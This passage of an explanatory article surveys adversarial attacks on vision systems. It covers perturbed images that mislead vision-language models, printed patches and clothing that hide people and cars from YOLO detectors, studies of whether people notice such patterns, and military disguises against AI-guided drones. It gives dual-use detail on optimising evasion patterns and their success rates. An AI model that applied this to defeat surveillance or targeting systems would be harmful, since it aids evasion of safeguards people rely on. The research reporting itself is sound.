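The attack makes a large change to a picture while keeping the network's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, it changed pictures by about 74 levels (RMS) until they looked like coloured noise, but the network kept the original label with nearly 100% confidence. A second network, used as a stand-in for people, recognised only 49% of them. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the network, but it was too small to measure the gap precisely. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful, which makes sense because it teaches a network to keep its answer when a picture changes, without teaching it when to give that answer up.

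### Models that describe pictures in words

Large vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in words, so they can describe a scene without choosing from a fixed list. The CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues directly compared one such model, GPT-4, with people. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the 2,629 pictures, compared with about 64% for the three people. The attack was designed to fool a different network, not GPT-4 or the people.

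Newer models are still vulnerable when attackers target them. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes pictures that mislead GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At ε = 16, participants recognized only about 30% of the altered pictures as altered. This measures whether people notice tampering rather than whether they can name the object. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog and a picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

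Vulnerability also varies greatly between models of similar size. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attackers got the answer they wanted from Granite-Vision, a small open model, more than 45% of the time with larger perturbations. They succeeded only about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision, another small open model, at every perturbation size tested.

*Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap in Adversarial Defenses Against Vision-Language Model-Based Plagiarism* (2026) tested whether perturbations could stop students from having a model do their coursework. On diagrams of logic circuits, the perturbations reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for strict consistency from 92.5% to 71.2%. The model could still answer most of the questions, and the researchers call the method a stopgap.

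Adversarial training can also help multimodal language models. In one example in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a model without this training described an altered photograph of a baseball player as a man in a wheelchair holding luggage. Versions with adversarial training still described a baseball player about to hit the ball.

People also do better on pictures that are hard to interpret but contain no computed perturbation. Lu and colleagues used scenes arranged to form a hidden shape, which people recognise easily. GPT-4o found the shape 15% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%, even though both were instructed to look for it. A much smaller network trained on pictures that gradually improved found it 36% of the time.

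These results don't establish a trend, because the studies used different pictures, attacks and measures, and none tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. To measure how much more like people's responses those of newer models have become, researchers would have to show people and successive models the same adversarial pictures and ask them the same question.

The study with GPT-5 also tested o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on part of a picture while it reasons. The model sometimes marked the altered area as uncertain, called it "glitchy" and zoomed in, but its final answer was still close to what the attacker wanted.

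## Printed patches and patterned clothing that hide people and cars from detectors

An attacker usually can't edit the image file, but can change what the camera records by wearing a patterned shirt or putting stickers on a sign. Since 2017, researchers have shown that such patterns can mislead classifiers and hide people and cars from detectors, although a pattern that works against one detector often fails against another. There is less evidence about how people perceive these patterns. Many researchers call their patterns natural or inconspicuous without having tested them on people.

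### How a patch works

A patch covers only a small part of the picture, but its colours are unrestricted. The linear model from the first section shows why this can be enough. There, shifting all 150,528 values by 2/255 moved the score by about 1.18. A patch that covers 5% of the picture controls about 7,526 values. If each moves by half its range, the score changes by

7,526 × 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 3.8,

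or about three times as much. Real networks are not linear over such large changes, so this is only a rough guide.

Making the pattern work outside the computer is harder. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list the obstacles in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, as do the light and the background, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. A camera may also fail to register a pattern as faint as the one in the altered panda image, so a physical pattern has to be stronger, and people can usually see it too.

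Designers deal with changing conditions by averaging over them. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, searched for the pattern p that

maximises the average of log P(target class | photograph x with p added at place l after change t),

where the average covers many photographs, places and changes, such as turning or resizing the patch. The logarithm heavily penalises a pattern that fails completely in some views. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while another gives it 60% from both. Their averages are about −2.3 and −0.5, so the search prefers the second pattern. Because the photographs vary as well, the finished patch does not depend on a particular scene, and people who know nothing about its design can print and use it.

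### The toaster, the stop sign and the cardboard square

In their best-known demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, which a classifier labelled "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put their printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also digitally inserted patches into 400 random photographs for each patch size. Success depended on patch size, and the computed patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster. The printed patch also fooled a phone app that they had not designed it for, but only when it filled much of the picture.

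Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must give the whole picture one label, so the most prominent item determines the label. They expected a detector to find a toaster and still find the banana. Hiding an object from a detector therefore requires a different kind of patch.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked a classifier they had built to recognise 17 kinds of US road sign. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier label it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tried, from 5 to 40 feet away. The margin over the next most probable label was often narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%. In video from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour, the stickers succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

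The researchers also cropped every picture by hand before giving it to the classifier. With partly random crops, the success rate averaged 70%. A self-driving car would first need a detector to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on detectors. Eykholt and colleagues later developed an improved version that worked on them.

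In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide people, who vary far more in appearance than stop signs. They designed a patch about 40 centimetres square to hold in front of the body and fool YOLOv2, which belongs to a popular family of fast detectors that anyone can download. YOLOv2 proposes many boxes and scores each one for how likely it is to contain an object and for what that object might be. The most effective patch lowered the score for containing an object.

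They tested the patches by adding them digitally to photographs of pedestrians and measuring recall, the share of people that the detector finds. Recall without a patch was 100% because they used the people the detector found in the unpatched photographs as the reference. It fell to 87.1% with a patch of random noise and to 26.5% with the best patch. Covering part of the body therefore accounts for about 13 points of the drop and the pattern for about 61.

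The printed version also worked well on video, but Thys and colleagues did not give a success rate for it. It had to be in the right position on the body, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. One of their less effective patches ended up looking like a teddy bear to the researchers, and the detector classified it as one.

### Newer clothing against newer detectors

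The 2019 cardboard patch no longer works well. In simulated street scenes, *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that it hid people from YOLOv5 only 12.6% of the time, about as often as randomly generated camouflage clothing did (12.8%). The patch's small area is one reason. Repeating the pattern over the whole outfit raised its success rate to 62.1%.

Their own clothing, which resembles military camouflage, succeeded 97.5% of the time in the same simulation. When people wore a printed version in front of a real camera, the success rate was above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In simulation, success fell with distance, from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres.

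*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested printed clothing with a surveillance camera mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. The clothing succeeded against YOLOv5 74.8% of the time and lowered the detector's average confidence from 84% to 39%. The paper also tested patterns computed on YOLOv2 against three later YOLO versions in simulation. AdvReal is an earlier pattern by some of the same researchers.

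| Pattern | Success rate against YOLOv2 | Recall of YOLOv8 | Recall of YOLOv10 | Recall of YOLOv12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 patch | 53% | 92% | 97% | 95% |
| AdvReal | 54% | 83% | 86% | 93% |
| AdvSerial | 90% | 64% | 67% | 92% |

The new clothing transferred fairly well to YOLOv8 and YOLOv10, but against YOLOv12 it was hardly better than the 2019 patch. An attacker with a copy of YOLOv12 could use it to compute a pattern directly and would probably do better. However, the three newer detectors were the smallest versions available, and Huang and colleagues note that larger models are generally more robust.

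The clothing also had little effect on a tracker that follows a person by matching each video frame to an earlier picture of them, without using a detector. Its failure rate rose only from 4.6% to 6.2%. The clothing affected trackers that rely on a detector much more, because they lose the person whenever the detector does.

A detector's age does not reliably predict whether a pattern will fool it. In physical tests of a vehicle camouflage, *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports that YOLOv3 was right only 1.1% of the time, while SSD, an older detector, was right 70.5% of the time. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes one printed outfit that got past several specialised defences. Its physical tests used two actors turning in circles, both in their twenties and at least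 178 centimetres tall, so they provide little evidence about other wearers.

### A shirt in Berlin and a Toyota in Las Vegas

In 2026, artist Simon Weckert presented a button-down shirt with blurry green and pink blobs, made in response to new police cameras at a Berlin subway stop. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing in front of a camera that ran the object detector YOLO. The box marked "PERSON" vanished when Koebler held up the shirt and came back when Koebler lowered it. Weckert does not claim that the shirt works on the Berlin cameras, because the police won't say which software they use. Weckert plans to make a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

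Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a camera made by Flock, a company known for its licence plate readers. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen says the test proved that the pattern works and that the project's patterns have defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms tried so far. The video of the drive had not been released when Swearingen said this. The pattern does not block the camera, so people watching the footage can still see the car.

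Both demonstrations show that a pattern can work on a particular occasion. Measuring a success rate would require many trials at different distances, angles and light levels, like those Wang and Huang's teams ran.

### Do people notice the pattern?

A pattern that hides a person or car from a detector can fail to deceive people in two ways. They may still see the person or car, or they may notice that the pattern looks odd. Researchers usually assume the first without testing it, which seems reasonable for something like a pink and green shirt. Most experiments with people study whether the pattern looks odd to them.

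Researchers have also often assumed that people would not find these attacks suspicious. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti because they expected people to ignore graffiti on a road sign, but they did not test this. Brown and colleagues suggested that people who notice a patch might take it for art. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 that their designers called natural or stealthy. The designers had run no experiment to support the claim for 11 of these attacks, and had asked people about only five.

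Some researchers use computed measures instead. *VFACamou* (2026) scores clothing by how closely its colours match the surroundings. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) proposes a measure of how obtrusive a patch is, but says that nobody has yet linked it to human perception.

Three studies asked people directly.

| Picture | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | Does it contain an artificial patch? | "Yes" 93.6% of the time |
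| Patch from PS-GAN, an earlier method | Same | "Yes" 89.9% |
| Patch blended into the scene | Same | "Yes" 37.0% |
| Untouched photograph | Same | "Yes" 12.2% |
| Plain adversarial patch | Is it natural and realistic? | "Yes" 19.0% |
| Faint perturbation over the whole picture (ε = 16) | Same | "Yes" 77.3% |
| Camouflage in a natural style | Same | "Yes" 80.7% |
| Ordinary patch next to a clean picture | Which is adversarial: left, right, both or neither? | Correct 94.5% |
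| Patch designed to be invisible, next to a clean picture | Same | Correct 4.2% |

The first four rows come from *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020), which collected 102 answer sheets. They include the most useful control, untouched pictures, because people looking for patches sometimes report one that isn't there. Participants reported a patch on the blended pictures three times as often as on the untouched ones, so blending made the patches much harder to notice but did not hide them completely.

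The next three rows come from *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) and are based on 1,953 judgments by 130 people. The participants saw only altered pictures, so the 80.7% can't be compared with a score for unaltered ones. They might have called some unaltered pictures unnatural too.

The 4.2% figure in the last row is from *IAP* (2025). The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and most already knew about adversarial examples, so inexperience can't explain why they missed the patches. But the image pairs were all digital, and a patch too faint for an expert to see on a screen may also be too faint to survive being printed and photographed.

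### Cars that look slightly wrong

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of naturalness. They used a driving simulator to produce 2,688 pictures of a car that carried one of five published attack patterns, a harmless painted design or no pattern. They varied the background, light, distance and camera angle. The 126 participants each looked at 320 of the pictures for 2.5 seconds per picture while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated how natural each one looked on a five-point scale.

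The plain car averaged 3.93 and the most natural-looking attack 2.77. One of the less natural attacks was AdvCam, whose camouflage people had called natural 80.7% of the time in a 2020 study. The two results are compatible, but they show how much a claim of naturalness depends on the test. The 2020 study asked a yes-or-no question about its own examples, while Li and colleagues recreated the method and applied it to a simulated car.

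Patterns also looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and changing the viewing conditions alone raised naturalness ratings by up to 35%. AdvCam looked less natural than an attack called UPC overall, but more natural at 10 metres. Showing people only a few flattering views can therefore make a pattern seem less conspicuous than it is.

People rated a picture as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. An odd pattern may attract the eye, or people may look longer at a car they already find odd. One of the five attacks was designed to avoid human attention, but it affected people's gaze no differently from the others.

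All the participants knew they were judging naturalness. A driver or guard has other things to do and might overlook a pattern that scored 2.77, so these ratings can't be used to estimate how often people would notice a pattern in daily life.

In other studies, people judged the patch alone. In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), 40 people rated nine patches from 1 to 7, and the new method's patches scored higher on average than earlier ones. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), 114 people ranked patches by naturalness, and some ranked computed patches above real pictures. These results show that a patch can look like a normal image, but not whether a person wearing one on a T-shirt would attract attention.

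In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), people compared methods of disguising vehicles in 30 photographs. They chose the result that best matched a reference area of the scene and, separately, the vehicle that looked most natural. They preferred the paper's new method, but this does not show that any of the disguised vehicles would go unnoticed.

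### The price of looking ordinary

A designer who wants a pattern to look ordinary has fewer patterns to choose from. If S(p) is how well pattern p works on the detector, then

the highest S(p) among natural-looking patterns ≤ the highest S(p) among all patterns.

A natural-looking pattern cannot be more effective than the best pattern of any kind. Experiments are needed to measure how much effectiveness a designer loses by making the pattern look natural.

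*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) tests an attack disguised as scratches and fading on a traffic sign. As the simulated damage increases, the attack succeeds more often, but the sign looks less like the clean original. In a blind test, 32 people rated the artificially worn signs nearly as natural as real ones. This disguise has an advantage over a patterned car because people expect old signs to be damaged.

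Other disguises weakened the attacks more. The natural-looking version of the 2025 vehicle camouflage stopped working from some angles. When Eykholt and colleagues arranged their stickers as graffiti lettering, the success rate in the stationary test was 67%, compared with 100% for abstract shapes, though they suspect poor alignment was partly to blame. Brown and colleagues' patch kept much of its effectiveness when they disguised it with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign.

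Comparisons between different methods can hide the trade-off, because no search is certain to find the best pattern. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, a natural-looking patch from 2021 hid people from YOLOv5 37.7% of the time, three times as often as the cruder patch from 2019. A camouflage-style outfit from 2023 reached 73.6%, and their own reached 97.5%. Better methods have made natural-looking patterns much more effective, but these results don't show whether the patterns look as natural as before. Wang and colleagues call theirs natural, but they report success rates only for detectors, and camouflage clothing may well stand out on a city street.

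IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* concludes that patches may fool detectors in overhead images but are themselves easy to detect, and questions whether they should be called camouflage.

### People and detectors looking for the same person

Ordinary camouflage is a useful comparison because it is designed to fool human observers. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) tested whether it affects a detector in the same way. They ran a small version of YOLOv4 on pictures that each showed one person in a camouflage suit, at different places in rural and urban scenes, and recorded its confidence that it had found a person.

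Participants did two tasks with the same kind of pictures. In the first, researchers timed their search for the camouflaged person. In the second, participants already knew where the person was and moved their gaze progressively further away or closer. This gave the largest angle from the centre of gaze at which they could still distinguish the person from the background. The angle is small when the person is well hidden.

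Overall, the detector's confidence agreed closely with both human measures, and it was lower where people took longer to find the target. The main differences appeared at close range, where high-contrast parts of the camouflage that break up the body's outline influenced the detector particularly strongly. *Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks* (Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found close agreement for a soldier moving through a rural scene.

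Work on animals supports the same conclusion. *SeamCam* (2026) uses a detector and a program that outlines objects to score how well an animal blends in. The scores agreed with human judgments on 78.8% of 2,290 pairs of pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Because they disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs, a designer can't simply replace human observers with such a score.

People also get better at breaking camouflage with practice. Branch, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets*, tested people who had trained to judge whether a camouflaged scene contained a target. Although they had not trained to locate the target, they could do so better than chance after seeing the scene for 50 milliseconds, and more accurately when they could look freely.

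Scenes that are hard for people are usually hard for detectors too, but adversarial clothing is meant to fool only detectors. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, random camouflage hid people from YOLOv5 12.8% of the time and the computed camouflage 97.5%, on the same body and against the same backgrounds. If people took equally long to find the wearer in both outfits, the computed pattern would be deceiving only the machine. None of these studies timed people searching for someone in adversarial clothing, so we don't know how much more it hides the wearer from detectors than from people.

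## Military disguises aimed at machine vision

The clothing and patch studies used a computer search against a known detector to find their patterns. Soldiers have tried to evade machine vision with a cardboard box, old tyres and white paint, and there are no reports that they used any computation to design these disguises. The disguises work because detectors are unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike their training images. People usually see through them at once, so they are useful only where software analyses the images without human review.

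### Somersaults, a cardboard box and a fir tree

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst and Army veteran, tells the best-known story of this kind in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The US military research agency DARPA was developing a robot that could detect people as part of Squad X, a programme to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings. According to Business Insider, the DARPA team spent six days training the robot with a group of Marines. The Marines then made up a game to test it, in which they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and eight of them tried to touch it before it detected them.

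HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that eight Marines got past a DARPA robot whose software had learned to detect people walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up holding branches from a fir tree. A witness quoted in the article could hear the two under the box giggling the whole time.

A somersaulting person is fully visible, but the head, arms and legs are in places where they rarely appear in pictures of people walking. The box works differently because it covers the person, so a detector that finds no person in the picture is, in a narrow sense, right. A human guard would also see only a box or a fir tree, but would know that neither moves by itself.

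Scharre uses the story to illustrate what WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) calls the "brittleness" of AI. The story is an anecdote from one witness, whom the book calls "Phil", and the press accounts repeat the same passage. They don't report how often the robot detected Marines who simply walked towards it, so there is no baseline for judging the tricks. The Marines had also spent six days with the system and may have learned what it responded to, which would be harder for an enemy.

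### Tyres on bombers

Around August 2023, Russia began laying old tyres on parked bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite photograph from 28 August shows them on the wings and central fuselage of a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) credits the military news site TWZ with first suggesting that Russia wanted to confuse Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones with image-matching seekers, which compare the camera image with a stored picture of the target. Tyres break up the smooth surface of a wing, so the two pictures match less well.

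In a discussion of AI models and data in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example". She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

Moore's remarks only partly support TWZ's theory, although Newdick treats them as confirmation. Moore was describing how vision models tend to behave, and in the published remarks didn't name a model, give an error rate or mention a Ukrainian weapon that missed. A model that has learned to recognise aircraft in general also works differently from a seeker that matches one stored picture, although tyres could plausibly disrupt both.

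In remarks reported by DefenseScoop, Moore focused more on speed. Putting tyres on an aircraft takes far less time than training a model to cope with them, so the side that relies on the model has to keep updating it quickly.

Anyone studying the satellite photograph from Engels can see a large bomber with tyres on it. The tyres could matter only once people are no longer checking the target, for example on the final approach of a long-range missile that identifies its own target. RFE/RL raises this possibility, and also reports that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles towards empty concrete.

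### Stripes on supply trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian Ural and KAMAZ army trucks painted with white patterns began appearing on social media. Some trucks had fairly straight stripes and others had leaf-like swirls, and the paint extended over the wheels and tyres. Newdick could not tell whether the painters had also used black or had only added white over the usual dark green.

Ukraine had recently stepped up its drone attacks on supply trucks far behind the front. One of the main drones it uses is the Hornet, developed by a US company that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded and funded. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report carried by Modern Ghana, describes the Hornet as a polystyrene aircraft with a two-metre wingspan that carries 4.5 kilograms and costs about $6,000. An officer of Ukraine's Azov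 corps says in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that the basic version flies up to 50 kilometres and that drones modified by the corps can strike at up to 250.

The purpose of the paint is inferred, but the inference is strong. A Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* said the paint was aimed at the Hornet's guidance system. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, said in the same article that the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting".

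### How paint could keep a truck off the target list

Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that military detectors learn to link colours, patterns and textures with labels. For Russian trucks, useful cues would include forest green paint and the letter Z, the symbol of the invasion. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, says dazzle paint pushes the vehicles out of distribution, so they no longer look like the detector's training images.

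The software doesn't have to mistake the truck for something else. A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score, and the system ignores scores below a threshold. If c is the confidence that an object is a military truck and t is the threshold, the drone flags the object only when

c ≥ t.

Paint works if it lowers the detector's confidence below the threshold for a strike, although Newdick notes that the truck may still be partly recognisable. The printed clothing tested by Huang and colleagues more than halved one detector's average confidence, but nobody has published corresponding figures for a striped truck.

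Ukraine could lower its drones' detection threshold, but the drones search for targets on roads that soldiers share with civilians, so they would also flag more civilian trucks. De Cubber says military detectors have to be narrow for this reason. Engineers who train a detector on military buses, for example, don't want it to flag school buses. But a detector that requires a close match will also reject a military truck that looks strange, which is why odd paint can work.

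On the other hand, a drone usually gets more than one look. If it flags a truck with probability p on each of n independent looks, the chance that it flags the truck at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the paint reduces the chance that a detector spots a truck in a single picture from 90% to 20%. Over ten independent looks, the chance of spotting it at least once is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. Real paint would do better than this because successive video frames are not independent, and a pattern that defeats the detector in one frame will probably defeat it in the next. Even so, a large drop in accuracy on single pictures might save few trucks.

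Someone painting stripes doesn't need a model or a computer, as the designer of an adversarial patch does, but cannot know whether stripes work better than spots.

In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, random camouflage hid people from a detector far less often than computed camouflage did. Random patterns may work better on trucks, however, because general-purpose detectors are trained on people in all sorts of clothes, whereas a detector of Russian trucks may have been trained on hardly any that weren't green.

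Russia might be able to compute a pattern that fools the Hornet's detector. Volunteers from an organisation that trains Russian drone pilots obtained a downed Hornet and wrote a 100-page report on its components. Anyone who copied the detector from the Hornet's memory could compute a pattern against it directly, but there is no public sign that anyone has done so.

### What dazzle did to a submarine's aim

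Dazzle camouflage uses high-contrast stripes or shapes to break up an object's outline without hiding it. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 to reduce the Royal Navy's losses to German submarines. The paint was meant to make a submarine crew watching through the periscope misjudge where the ship was going.

A torpedo could take a minute to arrive, so the crew had to aim ahead of the ship. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, explains in the article on zebra camouflage that they estimated speed and heading from visual cues such as the height of the masts and the angle on the bow. That angle is the one between the ship's course and the line from the ship to the submarine. For a torpedo that runs straight at a steady speed, the correct lead is given by

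sin(lead angle) = (ship's speed ÷ torpedo's speed) × sin(angle on the bow).

For a ship 1,000 metres away that crosses the line of sight at 12 knots, the angle on the bow is 90°, so a crew firing a 36-knot torpedo should aim 19.5° ahead. If the ship's paint makes them judge the angle as 50°, they will aim only 14.8° ahead, and the torpedo will cross the ship's path about 80 metres behind the point they meant to hit. A torpedo aimed at the middle of a 120-metre ship would therefore pass some 20 metres behind the stern.

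A drone doesn't need such a forecast because it can correct its course all the way down. In *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, Khomenko reports a related objection from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, that target-recognition software doesn't rely on the measurements of distance and movement that naval dazzle was designed to spoil. Newdick sees the same basic principle in the ship paint and the truck paint. This is partly right, since dazzle also made ships harder to identify, and the truck paint is meant to prevent identification. But the ship paint exploited an error of human judgement, so any success it had is weak evidence of how a detector will respond to a striped truck.

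Defense Express adds that dazzle had limited success on aircraft and largely disappeared when radar came into use during the Second World War. Navies have occasionally revived it since. The Canadian frigate *Regina* wore a dazzle scheme in an exercise in 2020.

### Where the operator looks at the picture

People notice a striped truck far more easily than a green one. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is worthwhile only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, either directly or through a drone's camera. Whether such places exist depends on how Ukraine divides the work between its operators and the software.

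Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) gives the defence ministry's description of a strike. An operator flies the drone to a designated area. The onboard software then takes over, navigates by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, and searches for military equipment. When the software recognises a target, it marks it (with a red square in videos of Hornet strikes), then steers the drone through the final dive.

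The Azov officer told TWZ that the whole process can run without a person, but the corps doesn't want to rely too much on AI. Its policy is that the operator alone decides whether to strike, after a target is marked and before the drone dives. RFE/RL reports that the Hornet offers a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which the operator selects an object, possibly one that the AI has flagged, and the drone completes the attack on its own.

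| Stage | Who or what examines the picture | What stripes could do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight to the search area | The operator | Nothing, as there is no target yet |
| Search along the road | Software, with the operator watching if the video link works | Keep the software from flagging the truck, but make it easier for a person to spot |
| Decision to strike | The operator, under Azov's policy | Very little, since a person can see that it is a truck |
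| Final dive | Software; no person has to look | Possibly make the software lose track of the truck |

The stripes are most likely to work during the search. An operator who watches the whole video would probably notice a striped truck sooner than a plain one. But the choose-and-forget attack could also let one person supervise several drones, and an operator who waits for red squares to appear may never look at a truck that the software missed.

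A person may not always approve the strike. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises it. The ministry's description goes from recognising a target to diving on it without mentioning approval. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, says that the Hornet can recognise a truck and select it as a target even without a connection to its pilot. If it strikes while disconnected, nobody sees the picture after the signal is lost. The manufacturer declined to discuss how the drone is piloted. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) still described battlefield drones as flown by remote human operators, so practice may differ between drones and units.

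The software's role has grown quickly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side was using AI drones on a large scale, and that drones with machine vision still needed people to identify their targets. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw". Some drones already steered themselves during the final approach, with mixed results. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The mistake did not require deceptive paint, and the operator's ability to tell a vehicle from debris was no help once the drone had locked on.

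### Infrared cameras and retraining

Stripes change what an ordinary camera records, but a thermal camera records heat, including that of a truck's engine. Branka Marijan of the Canadian research institute Project Ploughshares expects the paint to offer very little protection against drones that mainly use thermal cameras. Newdick says more cautiously that the paint may not affect infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, would first want to know whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature or whether crews combine it with thermal camouflage.

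The ministry says its software uses heat, shape and surface texture to tell real equipment from decoys. Paint would interfere mainly with texture, so a system that weighed all three might lose little accuracy. But the ministry was describing its strike drones in general, and published accounts of the Hornet mention two cameras without specifying whether either detects heat.

If the stripes do work, Ukraine can retrain the detector. Humphreys thinks this would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and start the cycle again. Collecting those images on the battlefield would be slow, but Newdick points out that engineers can also train detectors in a digital environment, where a program could produce trucks with any number of patterns. It is unclear whether training on many patterns would protect a detector against ones it has not seen.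 If it didn't, the Russians would keep the advantage that Moore described for the tyres, because they could repaint a truck faster than engineers could retrain the detector.

Retraining could also make the disguise a liability. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so a drone could be trained to detect the stripes and treat anything that carries them as hostile, which would make a plain green truck safer. Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might also react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. On roads shared by military and civilian vehicles, that mistake could kill civilians.

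### No measured effect

Neither side has published evidence on whether the stripes protect trucks. Most confident statements come from people with a stake in the answer, and some are about a different question.

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, joked that Ukrainian drones would hit zebras, ostriches and rhinoceroses alike. According to ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026), he argued that a strike's accuracy matters, not the target's appearance. That is convincing for a truck that someone has already found, but it doesn't address whether the software will find it. The Azov officer told TWZ that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, but was speaking within weeks of the first photographs and about Russian defences in general, including nets and men with shotguns along the roads.

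Russian commentators have been sceptical too. Charter 97 (2026) quotes the channel Two Majors, which wrote that the paint would help only if the truck were driving in a herd of zebras. The channel had shown the camouflage to the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and all three recognised both the truck and the attempt to disguise it. These are large general-purpose models, and they were given a still picture and no time limit. A Hornet has to find trucks with the small computer it carries, often from a height of about 200 metres. The test shows that some models can recognise a striped truck, but not that the Hornet's detector can.

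There seems to be no public report of a drone hitting a striped truck. One video of a hit would be weak evidence that the paint fails, because an operator might have picked out the truck by eye. The absence of videos doesn't show that the paint works, since few trucks may carry it. Published footage is also biased towards hits, because Ukrainian units post their successful strikes and a drone that flies past a truck without flagging it produces no clip. A Russian Telegram channel has put the Hornet's success rate above 80%, but gave no separate figures for painted and unpainted trucks.

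A proper test would compare how often the same software flags striped and plain trucks on the same roads, at similar distances and in similar light. Ukraine may have the recordings for this, but it has good reason to keep any result secret. Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting.

Within about two weeks of the first photographs, Russian forces were also trying a disguise that could work on people. Khomenko, in *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones*, cites a monitoring group's report of 8 June about a military Ural-4320 in northern Crimea. The truck had been repainted in civilian colours and altered to look like a commercial dump truck, and its driver wore civilian clothes. This could fool both a detector trained to ignore civilian trucks and an operator watching the video. The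 truck still had its military number plates, but they would be hard to read from a drone.

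## Decoys and misses that affect human observers

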